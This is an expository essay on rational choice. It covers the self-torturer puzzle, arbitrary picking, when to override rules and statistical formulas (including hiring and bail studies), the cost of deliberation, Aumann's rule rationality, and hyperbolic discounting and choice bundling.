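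Suppose the man plans to stop at 25, stops at 26 instead, and would still much rather be there than at 0. It is hard to see what he has done wrong. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman raise this objection against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that the man should keep to his plan because he would regret abandoning it. Bratman thought that if the man doesn't stop at 25, he has little reason to expect that he will stop anywhere short of the top. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has every reason to expect to stop before the top, since the top is plainly unacceptable. Bratman's argument works for a man who knows that he keeps going once he starts revising plans, but that is a fact about his psychology, and other people may be able to go one step further and stop.

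Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer needs no plan. He has two *vague projects*, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain, and no single turn of the dial decides whether he succeeds at either. They compare him to a writer who puts down the Sunday paper to get back to work on a book. Reading one more article would not have prevented the book, but always reading one more would have. On their account, the writer must work often enough, and is permitted to work at any given moment, even if they would rather be reading. Similarly, the self-torturer is permitted to stop at any of a range of settings. His wish for money rules out the lowest ones, and he acts irrationally only if he ends up with too little money or too much pain.

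This means that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is, which Arntzenius and colleagues deny. In support, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who believes at each offer that an accident caused his pain and expects no further offers. He makes the same turns of the dial as the ordinary self-torturer and ends in the same agony, but he doesn't seem irrational. They also imagine Barry, who has a bad back and gets a single offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse. Barry should surely accept, even if a self-torturer in the same amount of pain should stop. They conclude that whether a choice is rational depends on whether it belongs to a series.

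Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that it is misleading to describe the puzzle as one in which rational choices lead the man to a result that serves his preferences worse than his starting point did. His preferences are circular, so wherever he stops, he prefers another setting. Even if he never touches the dial, he would rather be at setting 1. So his preference for another setting can't be the whole objection to setting 1,000. One candidate for the rest comes from Tenenbaum and Raffman, who observe that he regards some results as unacceptable and would never pick the top setting if he could choose freely from the whole dial.

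### Whether every step is really better

Other critics deny that the man has a good reason to advance at every setting. If a single scale can measure how good each setting is for him, the overall change from 0 to 1,000 is the sum of the thousand changes along the way. Since he is worse off overall, at least one step must make him worse off, and advancing at that step is a mistake, though he may not be able to tell which step it is.

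In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson develops this view by comparing the puzzle with the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who keeps taking grains will eventually have no heap left. Most philosophers conclude that "one grain never makes the difference" is false at some point, though that point is vague or impossible to know. Elson thinks that "one more setting is always worth $10,000" is false in the same way.

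He illustrates the vague case with a precise one. A shepherd called John wants to build a cairn of 15 stones by nightfall, ten hours away. The cairn is worth 200 units to him. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and he gives up television worth 4 units to move it. Waiting another half-hour is better until he has just enough time left to build, so he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. This leaves him 140 units ahead. If no exact number of stones makes a cairn, he still has to start at some point, but nobody can say exactly when.

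Elson builds a similar model of the self-torturer, in which each setting brings money worth 5 units and the total pain is roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Going from 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 units of pain, which is less than the money is worth, but going from 10 to 11 adds about 5.9, which is more. By setting 16 the man would rather never have started. The best rule is to stop at 10, and a man who could see the figures would also stop there if he decided one setting at a time.

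Tenenbaum and Raffman rejected the comparison with the heap in a footnote. They said the self-torturer is deciding at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that whether the pain is worth the money can be vague too. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) adds that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. A person wants less pain at every level, and does not aim at a blurry standard of "relatively free of pain".

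Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had earlier proposed a way to detect the differences the man can't feel. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, he tries the settings many times in varying order and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting and weigh that against the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, which doesn't include what he would say at other times.

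Tenenbaum and Raffman also offer a case in which no hidden difference could help. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000. One cigarette seems worth the risk, but someone who smokes twenty a day for thirty years has about an 89 per cent chance of cancer. If each cigarette is equally pleasant, the smoker faces the same choice every time, so on the standard theory a person with stable preferences should always smoke or never smoke. They find this hard to believe, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly sensible.

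Samuelson's argument against his colleague also works in reverse. A smoker who would rather smoke one more cigarette, however many she has already smoked, must prefer the whole thirty years of smoking to none. Under the standard theory, she can smoke a few and quit only if something changes along the way, such as her enjoyment. If nothing changes, she most likely rounded a small risk down to zero when she considered one cigarette on its own.

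The critics have the stronger case about the self-torturer. Tenenbaum and Raffman can resist the argument from adding up steps only by denying that his pain and money can be measured on one scale. The claim that he gains at every step is appealing largely because it treats a difference he can't feel as no difference. Barry doesn't settle the matter, because the critics can say that he should refuse if his pain is already bad enough, though that sounds odd when the harm is imperceptible.

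### Picking a number

Even if the self-torturer should stop somewhere near 10, he may not be able to explain why he should stop at 10 rather than 11. The owner of the wine can't explain why to choose year 99 rather than year 100. Someone who wants to keep waiting will call any such number arbitrary.

Philosophers have long used the story of Buridan's ass to discuss arbitrary choice. A hungry donkey midway between two identical bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The Persian philosopher al-Ghazali had earlier told a similar story about a man and two equally tempting dates. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, reports a distinction that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in 1977. People *choose* when they prefer one option, and *pick* when they have no preference, as when they take one of several identical tins of soup from a supermarket shelf.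 Someone who demanded a reason for taking that tin and not the one beside it would have misunderstood what the shopper was doing. Some philosophers have nonetheless denied that picking is possible. Leibniz held that tiny perceptions always tip the balance, even if we don't notice them.

A person can therefore have a good reason to take a tin but no reason to take any particular one. The owner of the wine likewise has an excellent reason to open the bottle in some year, because never opening it is worth nothing. Unlike the tins, the years aren't equally good, since the wine is better in year 100 than in year 99. But whichever year the owner chooses, the next would be better, so that can't be a reason to prefer one year to another or to wait for ever.

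The gain from waiting another year also shrinks quickly. Waiting from year 999 to year 1,000 adds about a millionth of the wine's greatest possible value, a difference no owner could taste. Champagne remarks that a shopper could keep comparing the weights of two tins to more decimal places, but at some point she either finds them equal or stops caring. Similarly, stopping at 9 or 11 instead of 10 leaves the self-torturer in Elson's model less than 1 unit worse off, out of more than 30. If he can't tell which of the three settings is best, he loses little by picking any of them.

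Choosing a year to open the bottle doesn't by itself give the owner a reason to keep to it. In year 99 the owner can switch to year 200, and will be slightly better off as long as they do open the bottle then. But if they postpone every time, they will never drink the wine.

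## Rules for choosers who make mistakes

The owner of the wine knows exactly what another year will add. Someone whose estimates are sometimes wrong has a different reason to follow a rule, because ignoring a bad estimate can lead to a better result than acting on it.

The driver at the parking meter saves money by buying a ticket unless the warden has just left, but this works only if the driver can tell when she has left. Suppose the driver notices every real departure but sometimes thinks the warden has gone when she is only round the corner. On an evening when she has just left, the expected fine is 80p, so skipping the £3 ticket saves £2.20. On any other evening the expected fine is £4.80, so skipping the ticket loses £1.80.

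The warden leaves on one evening in five, so spotting her departures is worth 0.2 × £2.20 = 44p an evening. If the driver is wrong on a fraction *f* of the other evenings, the mistakes cost 0.8 × *f* × £1.80, or £1.44 × *f*. They cancel out the saving when *f* reaches about 31 per cent. A driver who is wrong more often than that would do better to buy a ticket every time. Always buying wastes £2.20 whenever the warden has gone, but for this driver that costs less overall than guessing wrongly on the other evenings.

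### When to trust an apparent exception

Rare exceptions are harder to exploit. An *override* means setting a rule aside in one case because that case seems to be an exception. Suppose only 2 per cent of cases are true exceptions, and the person applying the rule spots 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the ordinary cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the person flags 18 of the 20 exceptions and 98 of the 980 ordinary cases. If the person overrode the rule in all 116 flagged cases, only 18 of the overrides, or 15.5 per cent, would be for true exceptions.

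If the person overrides the rule in every flagged case, they gain 18 times and lose 98 times. Overriding is therefore worthwhile only if the gain from a correct override is more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times the loss from a mistaken one. If gains and losses are the same size, the person should follow the rule even in the cases they flag.

In general, let *b* be the share of true exceptions, *h* the share of them that the person spots, and *f* the share of ordinary cases the person wrongly flags. Overriding pays when

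gain ÷ loss > (1 − *b*)*f* ÷ (*bh*).

Spotting all 20 exceptions instead of 18 would lower the required ratio only from 5.4 to 4.9. Cutting false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it to 0.54, and overriding would then be worthwhile even if a mistake did more harm than a success did good. When exceptions are rare, avoiding false alarms matters much more than catching the last few exceptions.

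The person in this example classifies nine out of ten cases of each kind correctly, and may well feel 90 per cent sure that a flagged case is an exception. Someone who remembered how rare exceptions are would put the chance at 15.5 per cent and override the rule only when the stakes justified it. That person could decide case by case and do at least as well as the rule, apart from the time it takes. So a rule beats unreliable judgement only when the chooser also trusts that judgement more than it deserves.

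In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the psychologist Paul Meehl described an exception that clearly passes the test. A formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would set the formula aside.

Broken legs are rare, but doctors hardly ever report one by mistake. Suppose the professor has a newly broken leg on one night in 1,000, and the doctor wrongly reports one on one night in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights there would be 100 true reports and about one false one. Overriding the formula after each report would do more good than harm overall, even if a mistaken override did nearly 100 times as much harm as a correct one did good. A broken leg also has an obvious effect on whether someone goes out. An employer impressed by a firm handshake has much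 weaker grounds for an override, because it's easy to read too much into a handshake and its connection with good work is doubtful.

### People who overrule formulas

Meehl's book compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, a person judges a case from the information available. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table combines the information in the same way every time. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By one count, 63 studies favoured the mechanical method, 8 favoured the clinicians and 65 found similar performance. Training and experience made no measurable difference, and the clinicians fell further behind when the information included an interview. Perhaps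 interviews produce many impressions that seem to justify departing from the formula, but few that actually do.

These studies compare people with formulas, so they don't directly show what happens when someone can see a formula's answer and overrule it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this at 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms wanted people who would stay, because new workers got several weeks of paid training and half left within about three months. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed just over 25 per cent longer.

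The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. A recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than a colleague's at the same location hired people whose time in the job was about 6 per cent shorter. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they had learned something useful about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

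Firms sometimes later hired applicants whom recruiters had at first passed over. Among these, green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants about 12 per cent longer. Where Hoffman and colleagues could measure output per hour, they found no sign that recruiters had accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

The study's main weakness is that the firms' data did not include job offers, so a green applicant who turned down a job looks the same as one whom the recruiter rejected. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where refusals are less likely to explain the exceptions.

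Bail decisions allow a closer comparison, because courts often assign judges to cases more or less at random. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. Each judge received scores predicting whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

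A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with the score about who is risky. To separate this motive from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Nobody could observe what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from how misconduct varied with the release rate across judges, extending the pattern to a judge who released everyone below a given score.

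On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and the remaining 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to override it. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 and 10 per cent figures when they published the study in a journal in 2025.

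The successful judges overrode the score about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that did not go into the score. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although that arrest had almost no bearing on the defendants now in front of them.

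A court might want to let only the skilled judges override the score. But Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who were skilled much more reliably than they could identify which ones were, because the results for individual judges were too imprecise. The skilled judges were similar to the rest in age and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

Making judges override less often doesn't necessarily help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed. These judges were responding to public scrutiny, and the result may depend on which overrides a judge gives up. The form of the advice matters too. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*,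 describes evidence that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same.

Discretion has done better in some other fields. Hoffman and colleagues cite Danielle Li and Leila Agha's finding that expert reviewers of scientific proposals add useful information that CVs and numerical measures miss. They also cite evidence that managers' discretion in assessing performance can be valuable in a highly skilled service profession. In child welfare, some research suggests that caseworkers who override risk scores improve accuracy and may reduce racial disparities. Angelova and colleagues mention a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. This may be because they know more, but the finding alone doesn't show that they are healthier as a result.

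Conditions favoured the hiring test over human judgement. Its designers had matched applicants' answers with later performance in a single, fairly uniform kind of job, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A scientific reviewer, by contrast, can read the proposal itself, and a count of past publications is no substitute for that. Overriding a formula is most likely to help when the person has relevant information that the formula leaves out and has had enough feedback to learn how to use it.

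### The cost of thinking

Even a person with excellent judgement may prefer a rule, because judging each case takes time. In his lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann said that he fastens his seat belt even to drive round the block at 10 kilometres an hour, because in the time it would take to work out whether the trip was long enough to justify it, he could make the trip three times. His fellow game theorist Reinhard Selten carried an umbrella everywhere, including the Negev desert in summer. Selten had adopted the habit in Germany, where the weather changes quickly, and couldn't be bothered to revise it for Israel. Aumann would recommend following a rule in only a few kinds of case, including those where working out the better act is too much trouble.

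The same consideration can justify thinking for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose each round of thinking about a purchase costs a buyer $2 in time. For four purchases out of five, the first round improves the choice by $10 on average, the second by $5, the third by $3 and the fourth by $1. For the fifth, the first round improves the choice by $10 and further rounds add nothing. To find out whether another round is worthwhile, the buyer must pause to consider it, which costs 50 cents.

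A buyer who always thinks for three rounds gains $18 − $6 = $12 on the usual kind of purchase and $10 − $6 = $4 on the other, or $10.40 on average. A buyer who pauses after every round stops at the right time, but pays for three pauses on the usual purchases and one on the others, and so gains $10.50 and $7.50, or $9.90 on average. Always thinking for three rounds wastes $4 on one purchase in five but still gains 50 cents more on average. Pausing would be better if each pause cost less than about 30 cents.

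But the buyer also has to decide how long to think about the budget, which seems to require deciding how long to think about that decision, and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related problem in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the time and effort of thinking without running into paradox. Economists tried to do this by assuming that people choose the best procedure for making a decision, given the time and effort it takes. But someone who can't work out the best act may not be able to work out the best procedure either.

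In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) argued that this regress need not defeat the economists' approach. One of his examples is a choice between $100 and an unknown sum, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Suppose the chooser thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Both options are then worth $100 on average, but a chooser who knew the answer could take the $200 when it was available and the $100 otherwise, for an average of $150. Finding out is therefore worth up to $50. But the chooser may not know how hard the calculation is or whether a calculator can handle it. They could buy a book of methods first, but may not know whether it would help.

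Lipman represented this by building up the chooser's options in stages. He started with the acts, then added procedures for choosing an act, then procedures for choosing a procedure, and so on. Each stage also brings new uncertainty about the options it adds. Lipman asked whether this process ever covers every option and all the chooser's uncertainty about them. Going through all the finite stages is generally not enough, because a procedure could use one calculation from each stage in turn and so wouldn't belong to any of them.

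But mathematicians can continue such a sequence beyond all the finite stages. Lipman proved that if there is some limit on how much a single calculation can reveal, the sequence eventually reaches a stage where nothing remains to be added. The list then contains every way the chooser could think further and the chooser's impression of how good each one is. No higher decision remains, so the chooser takes the option that seems best. The chooser doesn't have to work through the infinite sequence, which the economist uses only to construct the model.

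Lipman's proof shows that we can assume people choose the procedure they think is best and still treat their rationality as limited. The buyer can't use it to work out how long to think. As Lipman acknowledged, the proof shows that a suitable list exists but not how to construct it, and it takes the chooser's impressions as given, however mistaken. In practice, the buyer can stop the regress by choosing a budget roughly and reusing it many times. If it takes $20 worth of thought to find a budget that saves 50 cents per purchase, the savings cover that after 40 purchases, even if $20 wasn't exactly the right amount to spend.

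### Rules that nobody chose

Few people have calculated a thinking budget or measured their rate of false alarms. According to Aumann's theory of rule rationality, they may still follow rules that do best on the whole. Aumann (2017) described these rules in *Rule Rationality* as mostly subconscious. People acquire them through evolution, learning or copying others, and often follow them because of a feeling or some other mechanism. For example, people eat because they are hungry, without calculating how much energy they need.

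Aumann argues that these rules sometimes fail because evolution works on common situations. He used this argument in *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) to reconcile two views of human behaviour. Mainstream economists assume that people pursue their interests as well as they can, while behavioural economists find that people use rules of thumb and often do badly. Aumann answers that the rules usually work well but may work poorly in exceptional or contrived situations, which would include many laboratory experiments.

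Aumann's most striking example is an experiment on bees that the entomologist Andreas Bertsch carried out around 1985. Bertsch released young bees among artificial blue and yellow flowers, and at first put nectar only in the blue ones. After a few weeks he moved the nectar to the yellow flowers. The bees kept going to the blue flowers and starved, without ever trying a yellow one. Aumann's explanation is that bees can learn where to find food only early in life. In nature this works, because a kind of flower that gives nectar in the second week will go on giving it, so there was no selection pressure for bees to cope with a switch like Bertsch's. Bertsch never published the experiment, so Aumann's account is difficult to check.

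The evidence about people is firmer. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran around 1981, two strangers in separate rooms have 100 Deutschmarks to divide. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it, and if it is rejected, neither gets anything. Players usually rejected an offer of 20 marks, even though they seemed better off accepting any sum, since the two played only once and never learned who the other was. Most proposers offered 35 marks or more. Other researchers have since found similar behaviour.

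Aumann suggests that the second player is following the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach". Pride and the wish for revenge make people follow it. In everyday life, someone who accepts a bad deal may get a reputation for being easy to exploit, so refusing it can help them later. In the experiment there is no later occasion and nobody to impress, but the insult still hurts. Aumann said he would advise a student to take the 20 marks, though he admitted he might not take them himself.

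Critics of this kind of explanation object that almost any behaviour can be called the product of a good rule. If an act benefits the person who does it, it supports the theory, and if it doesn't, one can always say that the situation was unusual. In the ultimatum game, for example, a player who followed the rule "Never turn down free money", which is also good in most situations, would accept the 20 marks. Had most players accepted, Aumann could have explained that just as easily. The theory doesn't define which situations count as the same kind, so we can't use it to predict which of the two rules the players will apply.

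The objection is weaker when there is independent evidence of the mechanism behind a rule. If bees can learn only when young, then bees that experience the switch early enough should find the yellow flowers, and an experiment could show that they don't. The explanation of the ultimatum game could be tested similarly. Aumann thinks people may revise learned rules when their circumstances change. If so, people who play many anonymous games against different strangers should gradually become more willing to accept low offers. Without such predictions, calling a refusal rule-rational adds little to the observation that people refuse.

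A rule may not suit the person who now follows it, even if its origin is well understood. Eating when hungry is a good rule where food is scarce, but Aumann noted that very overweight people would often do better not to eat when they feel hungry. They may know this and eat anyway, so better information would not be enough to help them.

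## Temptation and the choice made as one of a series

Someone may take a second helping knowing it is a mistake, without having misjudged anything. Before dinner they preferred to skip it, but at the table they prefer to have it. When preferences change like this between planning and acting, the best policy in advance can differ from the best act in the moment, even for someone who gets every probability right.

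### How a preference reverses

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists and psychologists call discounting. Under *exponential discounting*, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, it loses value quickly over the first days and more slowly after that. The usual hyperbolic formula is

V = A/(1 + kD),

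where *A* is what the reward is worth when it arrives, *D* is the delay, *k* measures impatience and *V* is what the reward is worth now.

Suppose a footballer's friends go to the pub every third evening. Drinking with them is worth 50 to him at the time. Staying sober is worth 100, but he gets the benefit at training a day and a half later. If his *k* is 1 per day, staying sober is worth only 100/(1 + 1.5) = 40 to him at the pub, so he drinks. A day earlier he preferred to stay sober, because drinking was then worth 50/2 = 25 and staying sober 100/3.5 = 28.6. His preference switches half a day before he reaches the pub.

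The psychiatrist George Ainslie compares temptation to walking towards a low building with a taller one behind it in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*. From a distance the taller building stands out, but close up the low one hides it.

An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. Suppose a second footballer also values the benefit of sobriety at 40 when he is at the pub, but discounts exponentially, so that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.543. A day earlier, the drink was worth 27.1 to him and the training session 21.7, so the drink was already ahead by the same ratio of five to four. He may drink more than his coach would like, but he never breaks a resolution to stay sober, because he preferred the drink the day before too.

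### Ten evenings valued together

Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation by *bundling*, which means valuing a choice as if it settled all later choices of the same kind. Suppose the first footballer has ten evenings at the pub ahead of him, starting tonight, and compares drinking on all ten with staying sober on all ten. The drinks come after 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 27 days, and are worth

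50 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/7 + … + 1/28) = 90.3.

The training sessions come a day and a half after each evening, and are worth

100 × (1/2.5 + 1/5.5 + 1/8.5 + … + 1/29.5) = 107.5.

Sobriety is the better choice, although he would still rather drink if he thought only of tonight. Even three evenings are just enough to favor sobriety, at 69.9 against 69.6 for drinking.

This works because a wait of a day and a half matters less when it starts later. If the wait starts tonight, it cuts the value of a reward by 60 per cent. If it starts three days from now, the cut is 27 per cent, and on the tenth evening it is only 5 per cent. The training session is worth twice as much as the drink, so it remains the more valuable option whenever the cut is less than half, as it is on every evening except tonight. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* explains that the later pairs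 in a bundle are like choices seen from a distance, where the larger reward already looks better.

Bundling does not change the exponential discounter's preference. Each three-day delay multiplies the value of both the drink and the training session by 0.16, so a series of ten multiplies both values by 1 + 0.16 + 0.16² + …, or about 1.19. The ten drinks are worth 59.5 and the ten training sessions 47.6, the same five-to-four ratio as in a single choice.

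### Experiments with forced bundles

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested this arithmetic with eight rats by making a single choice determine a series of rewards. One lever delivered sugar solution at once, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres, and the other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some of the 72 sessions each press produced one reward, and in the rest it produced the chosen reward three times in a row, at the same delay each time. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when it came in threes. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, because at other sizes nearly all the choices went one way. The rats presumably had no resolutions to keep, so bundling rewards can favour patience even in an animal that doesn't think about its own character.

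Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, asked 252 people online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each person was indifferent. They then split the same totals into three or nine instalments. Keeping the totals fixed mattered because people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and bundles in earlier experiments had also contained more money. The typical person would wait 266 days for the single larger payment, 443 days for each of three instalments and 715 days for each of nine. On average, these delays were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicted from people's answers about single payments, but individuals varied widely. The money was also imaginary, and people may be less patient with real payments.

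The footballer's difficulty is that he doesn't have to treat all ten evenings alike. He can stay sober tonight and drink on the next nine, or the reverse.

### Do people bundle on their own?

In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Bénabou and Tirole describe a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Kirby and Guastello. For each person, Kirby and Guastello first found two sums of money such that the person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in ten. They then offered the immediate choice again, adding that the same offer would return after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and that the person could choose differently each time. This led 33 per cent to switch to the larger, later sum. In a second group, which was also told that today's choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time,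 46 per cent switched, but the sample was too small to show that this information made a difference. In a third group, which had to choose once for the whole series, 84 per cent switched.

The gap between 33 and 84 per cent suggests that many people want the patient series but do not choose patiently today when they remain free to change later. The 33 per cent may itself overstate voluntary bundling, because Kirby and Guastello had picked pairs of sums that showed a reversal in a first measurement, and some people will answer differently the second time by chance. None of the three groups faced the single choice again on its own, so we can't tell how many people changed their answers for that reason.

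Bénabou and Tirole say the advice about later offers was truthful, but Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues say in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (2018) that Kirby and Guastello never came back for the later choices. Ainslie and colleagues also object that telling the second group that today's choice predicts later ones amounts to telling them the hypothesis.

Ainslie and colleagues ran their own experiment with 230 students and real payments. Some students chose between a smaller sum and a larger one 28 days later. Others saw two or three such choices side by side, starting 35 days apart, and could answer each differently. Ainslie and colleagues estimated that exponential discounting described 29.5 per cent of the single choices but 73.7 per cent of the bundled ones. The share was 24 percentage points lower with two choices than with three. These estimates are rough, since the 95 per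 cent confidence interval for the increase from single to bundled choices runs from about 7 to 82 percentage points.

They concluded that this was the first properly controlled evidence of bundling in people. The result shows that people choose more consistently when they see several choices together. But the students made all their choices in the same session, so a student could take the smaller sum today and commit to the larger one for next month. The footballer can't commit in advance, because next week he will be in the pub again with the drink in front of him.

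*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers four bundling experiments, three of which reduced discounting. One of the four, by Hofmeyr and colleagues, included smokers. Stein and Madden report that merely suggesting to these smokers that their present choices predicted their future ones made them more patient about money. Ainslie and colleagues doubt that result because each offer depended on the subject's earlier answers, which can give people a reason to misstate their preferences. There is good evidence that forced bundles make people more patient, but little evidence that people create such bundles for themselves.

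### "Just this once"

For the footballer, drinking tonight and staying sober on the other nine evenings is an even better plan than staying sober on all ten. Tonight's drink is worth 50 and the nine later training sessions are worth 67.5, for a total of 117.5, compared with 107.5 for staying sober throughout.

Michael Bratman, who thought the self-torturer should keep to his plan, raised the corresponding objection to Ainslie, that tonight's choice does not cause the later ones. The footballer gains 10 by drinking tonight whether he is going to stay sober on the other nine evenings or drink on all of them. It therefore seems to be a mistake to count the nine later training sessions as a reason to stay sober tonight. Satan used the same form of argument to persuade Eve to take each piece of apple.

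Ainslie replies that tonight's choice is evidence of what the person will choose later. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, he describes a tempted person as "genuinely ignorant of what his future choices will be". The footballer can best predict what he will do in the pub next week from what he has done there before, and tonight's choice may determine whether he expects to give in. This applies only to someone who is unsure whether he will resist. A man who has never had trouble refusing a drink learns little from refusing another, and one who has given in every time has already lost hope.

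That an act would be evidence of something good isn't by itself a good reason to do it, although people sometimes act for that reason. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people kept a hand in very cold water longer if they had been led to believe that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart, even though holding out couldn't make their hearts healthier. If staying sober tonight were only a sign of staying sober later, Bratman's objection would succeed.

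But the footballer's expectations affect what he does next, which isn't true of a heart. Suppose he drinks tonight and concludes that he always will. The next evening he has no sober series to protect, so he compares 50 with 40 and drinks again. If he stays sober tonight and comes to trust himself, he has a series to lose the next evening, so refusing the drink is worthwhile. Tonight's choice can therefore influence later ones by changing what he believes about himself. Bratman's objection still holds for anyone whose later choices don't depend on such beliefs.

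So it matters how likely the footballer is to return to his rule after an exception. Suppose that if he stays sober tonight, he will stay sober on the other nine evenings, and that if he drinks tonight, he will either stay sober on all nine or drink on all nine. In the pub, he then values the exception more than staying sober only if the chance that he returns to sobriety is above 63 per cent. A day earlier, he would have rejected the exception even if he had been certain to return, because he then preferred the training session to the drink.

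"Just this once" is most believable when the occasion is rare and easy to recognise. If a man who is trying not to drink does so on New Year's Eve, he learns little about what he will do on an ordinary Tuesday. If he drinks because he has had a tiring day, the same excuse will be available next week, so he is in effect deciding about every tiring day. Ainslie and colleagues list other excuses, such as being on holiday or never having another chance to eat a certain dish. They regard such excuses as attempts to separate the present case from the series it would otherwise endanger. An excuse can also become a permanent exception. Someone who decides that he simply has to smoke after a meal can keep his rule at other times but no longer tries to resist after meals.

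The psychologist Howard Rachlin held that self-control lies in a pattern of behaviour over time. On his view, sobriety is a feature of how someone lives over months, not of any single evening. A person may value the whole pattern more than the sum of its parts. In bundling, by contrast, the value of a series is exactly the sum of the discounted values of its rewards. Ainslie and colleagues come closer to Rachlin when they discuss a woman who wants to be the kind of person who jogs. She can stay in bed on her birthday and still be that kind of person, although she would be breaking a rule that she must jog every day.

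Rachlin's view explains why a person might care about more than tonight's drink and tonight's training session. The difficulty remains, because one drink doesn't stop a life from being mostly sober, and the footballer can say so every time. The writer with the Sunday paper was in the same position, since reading one more article was never enough to prevent the book.

### Learning about oneself from one's own acts

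Bénabou and Tirole give a precise account of how a lapse could do lasting damage. They study personal rules that nobody else enforces, such as smoking only after meals or writing five pages a day. They mention New York taxi drivers who seem to work each day until they have earned a target sum. Such a target may stop a driver from going home early, but it isn't obvious what keeps him working on a slow day, when he is alone and exhausted.

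In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people do not know how strong their own will is. They discover it when they face a craving, but later can't accurately recall how the craving felt. They are more likely to remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their past acts. Bénabou and Tirole support the assumption about inaccurate recall with research on painful medical procedures, in which patients' later judgements differed systematically from what they had reported moment by moment.

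In an example of the model, a smoker faces the same situation on two successive days. Each morning she can either smoke straight away or try to hold out. Smoking straight away is worth 3 to her but feels like 5 while she is tempted. If she tries to hold out, a craving comes in the afternoon. If she gives up then, her partial success is worth 4. If she holds out, she gains 10 in health and loses 4 to discomfort, but during the craving the discomfort feels like 5 if her will is strong and 6.7 if it is weak.

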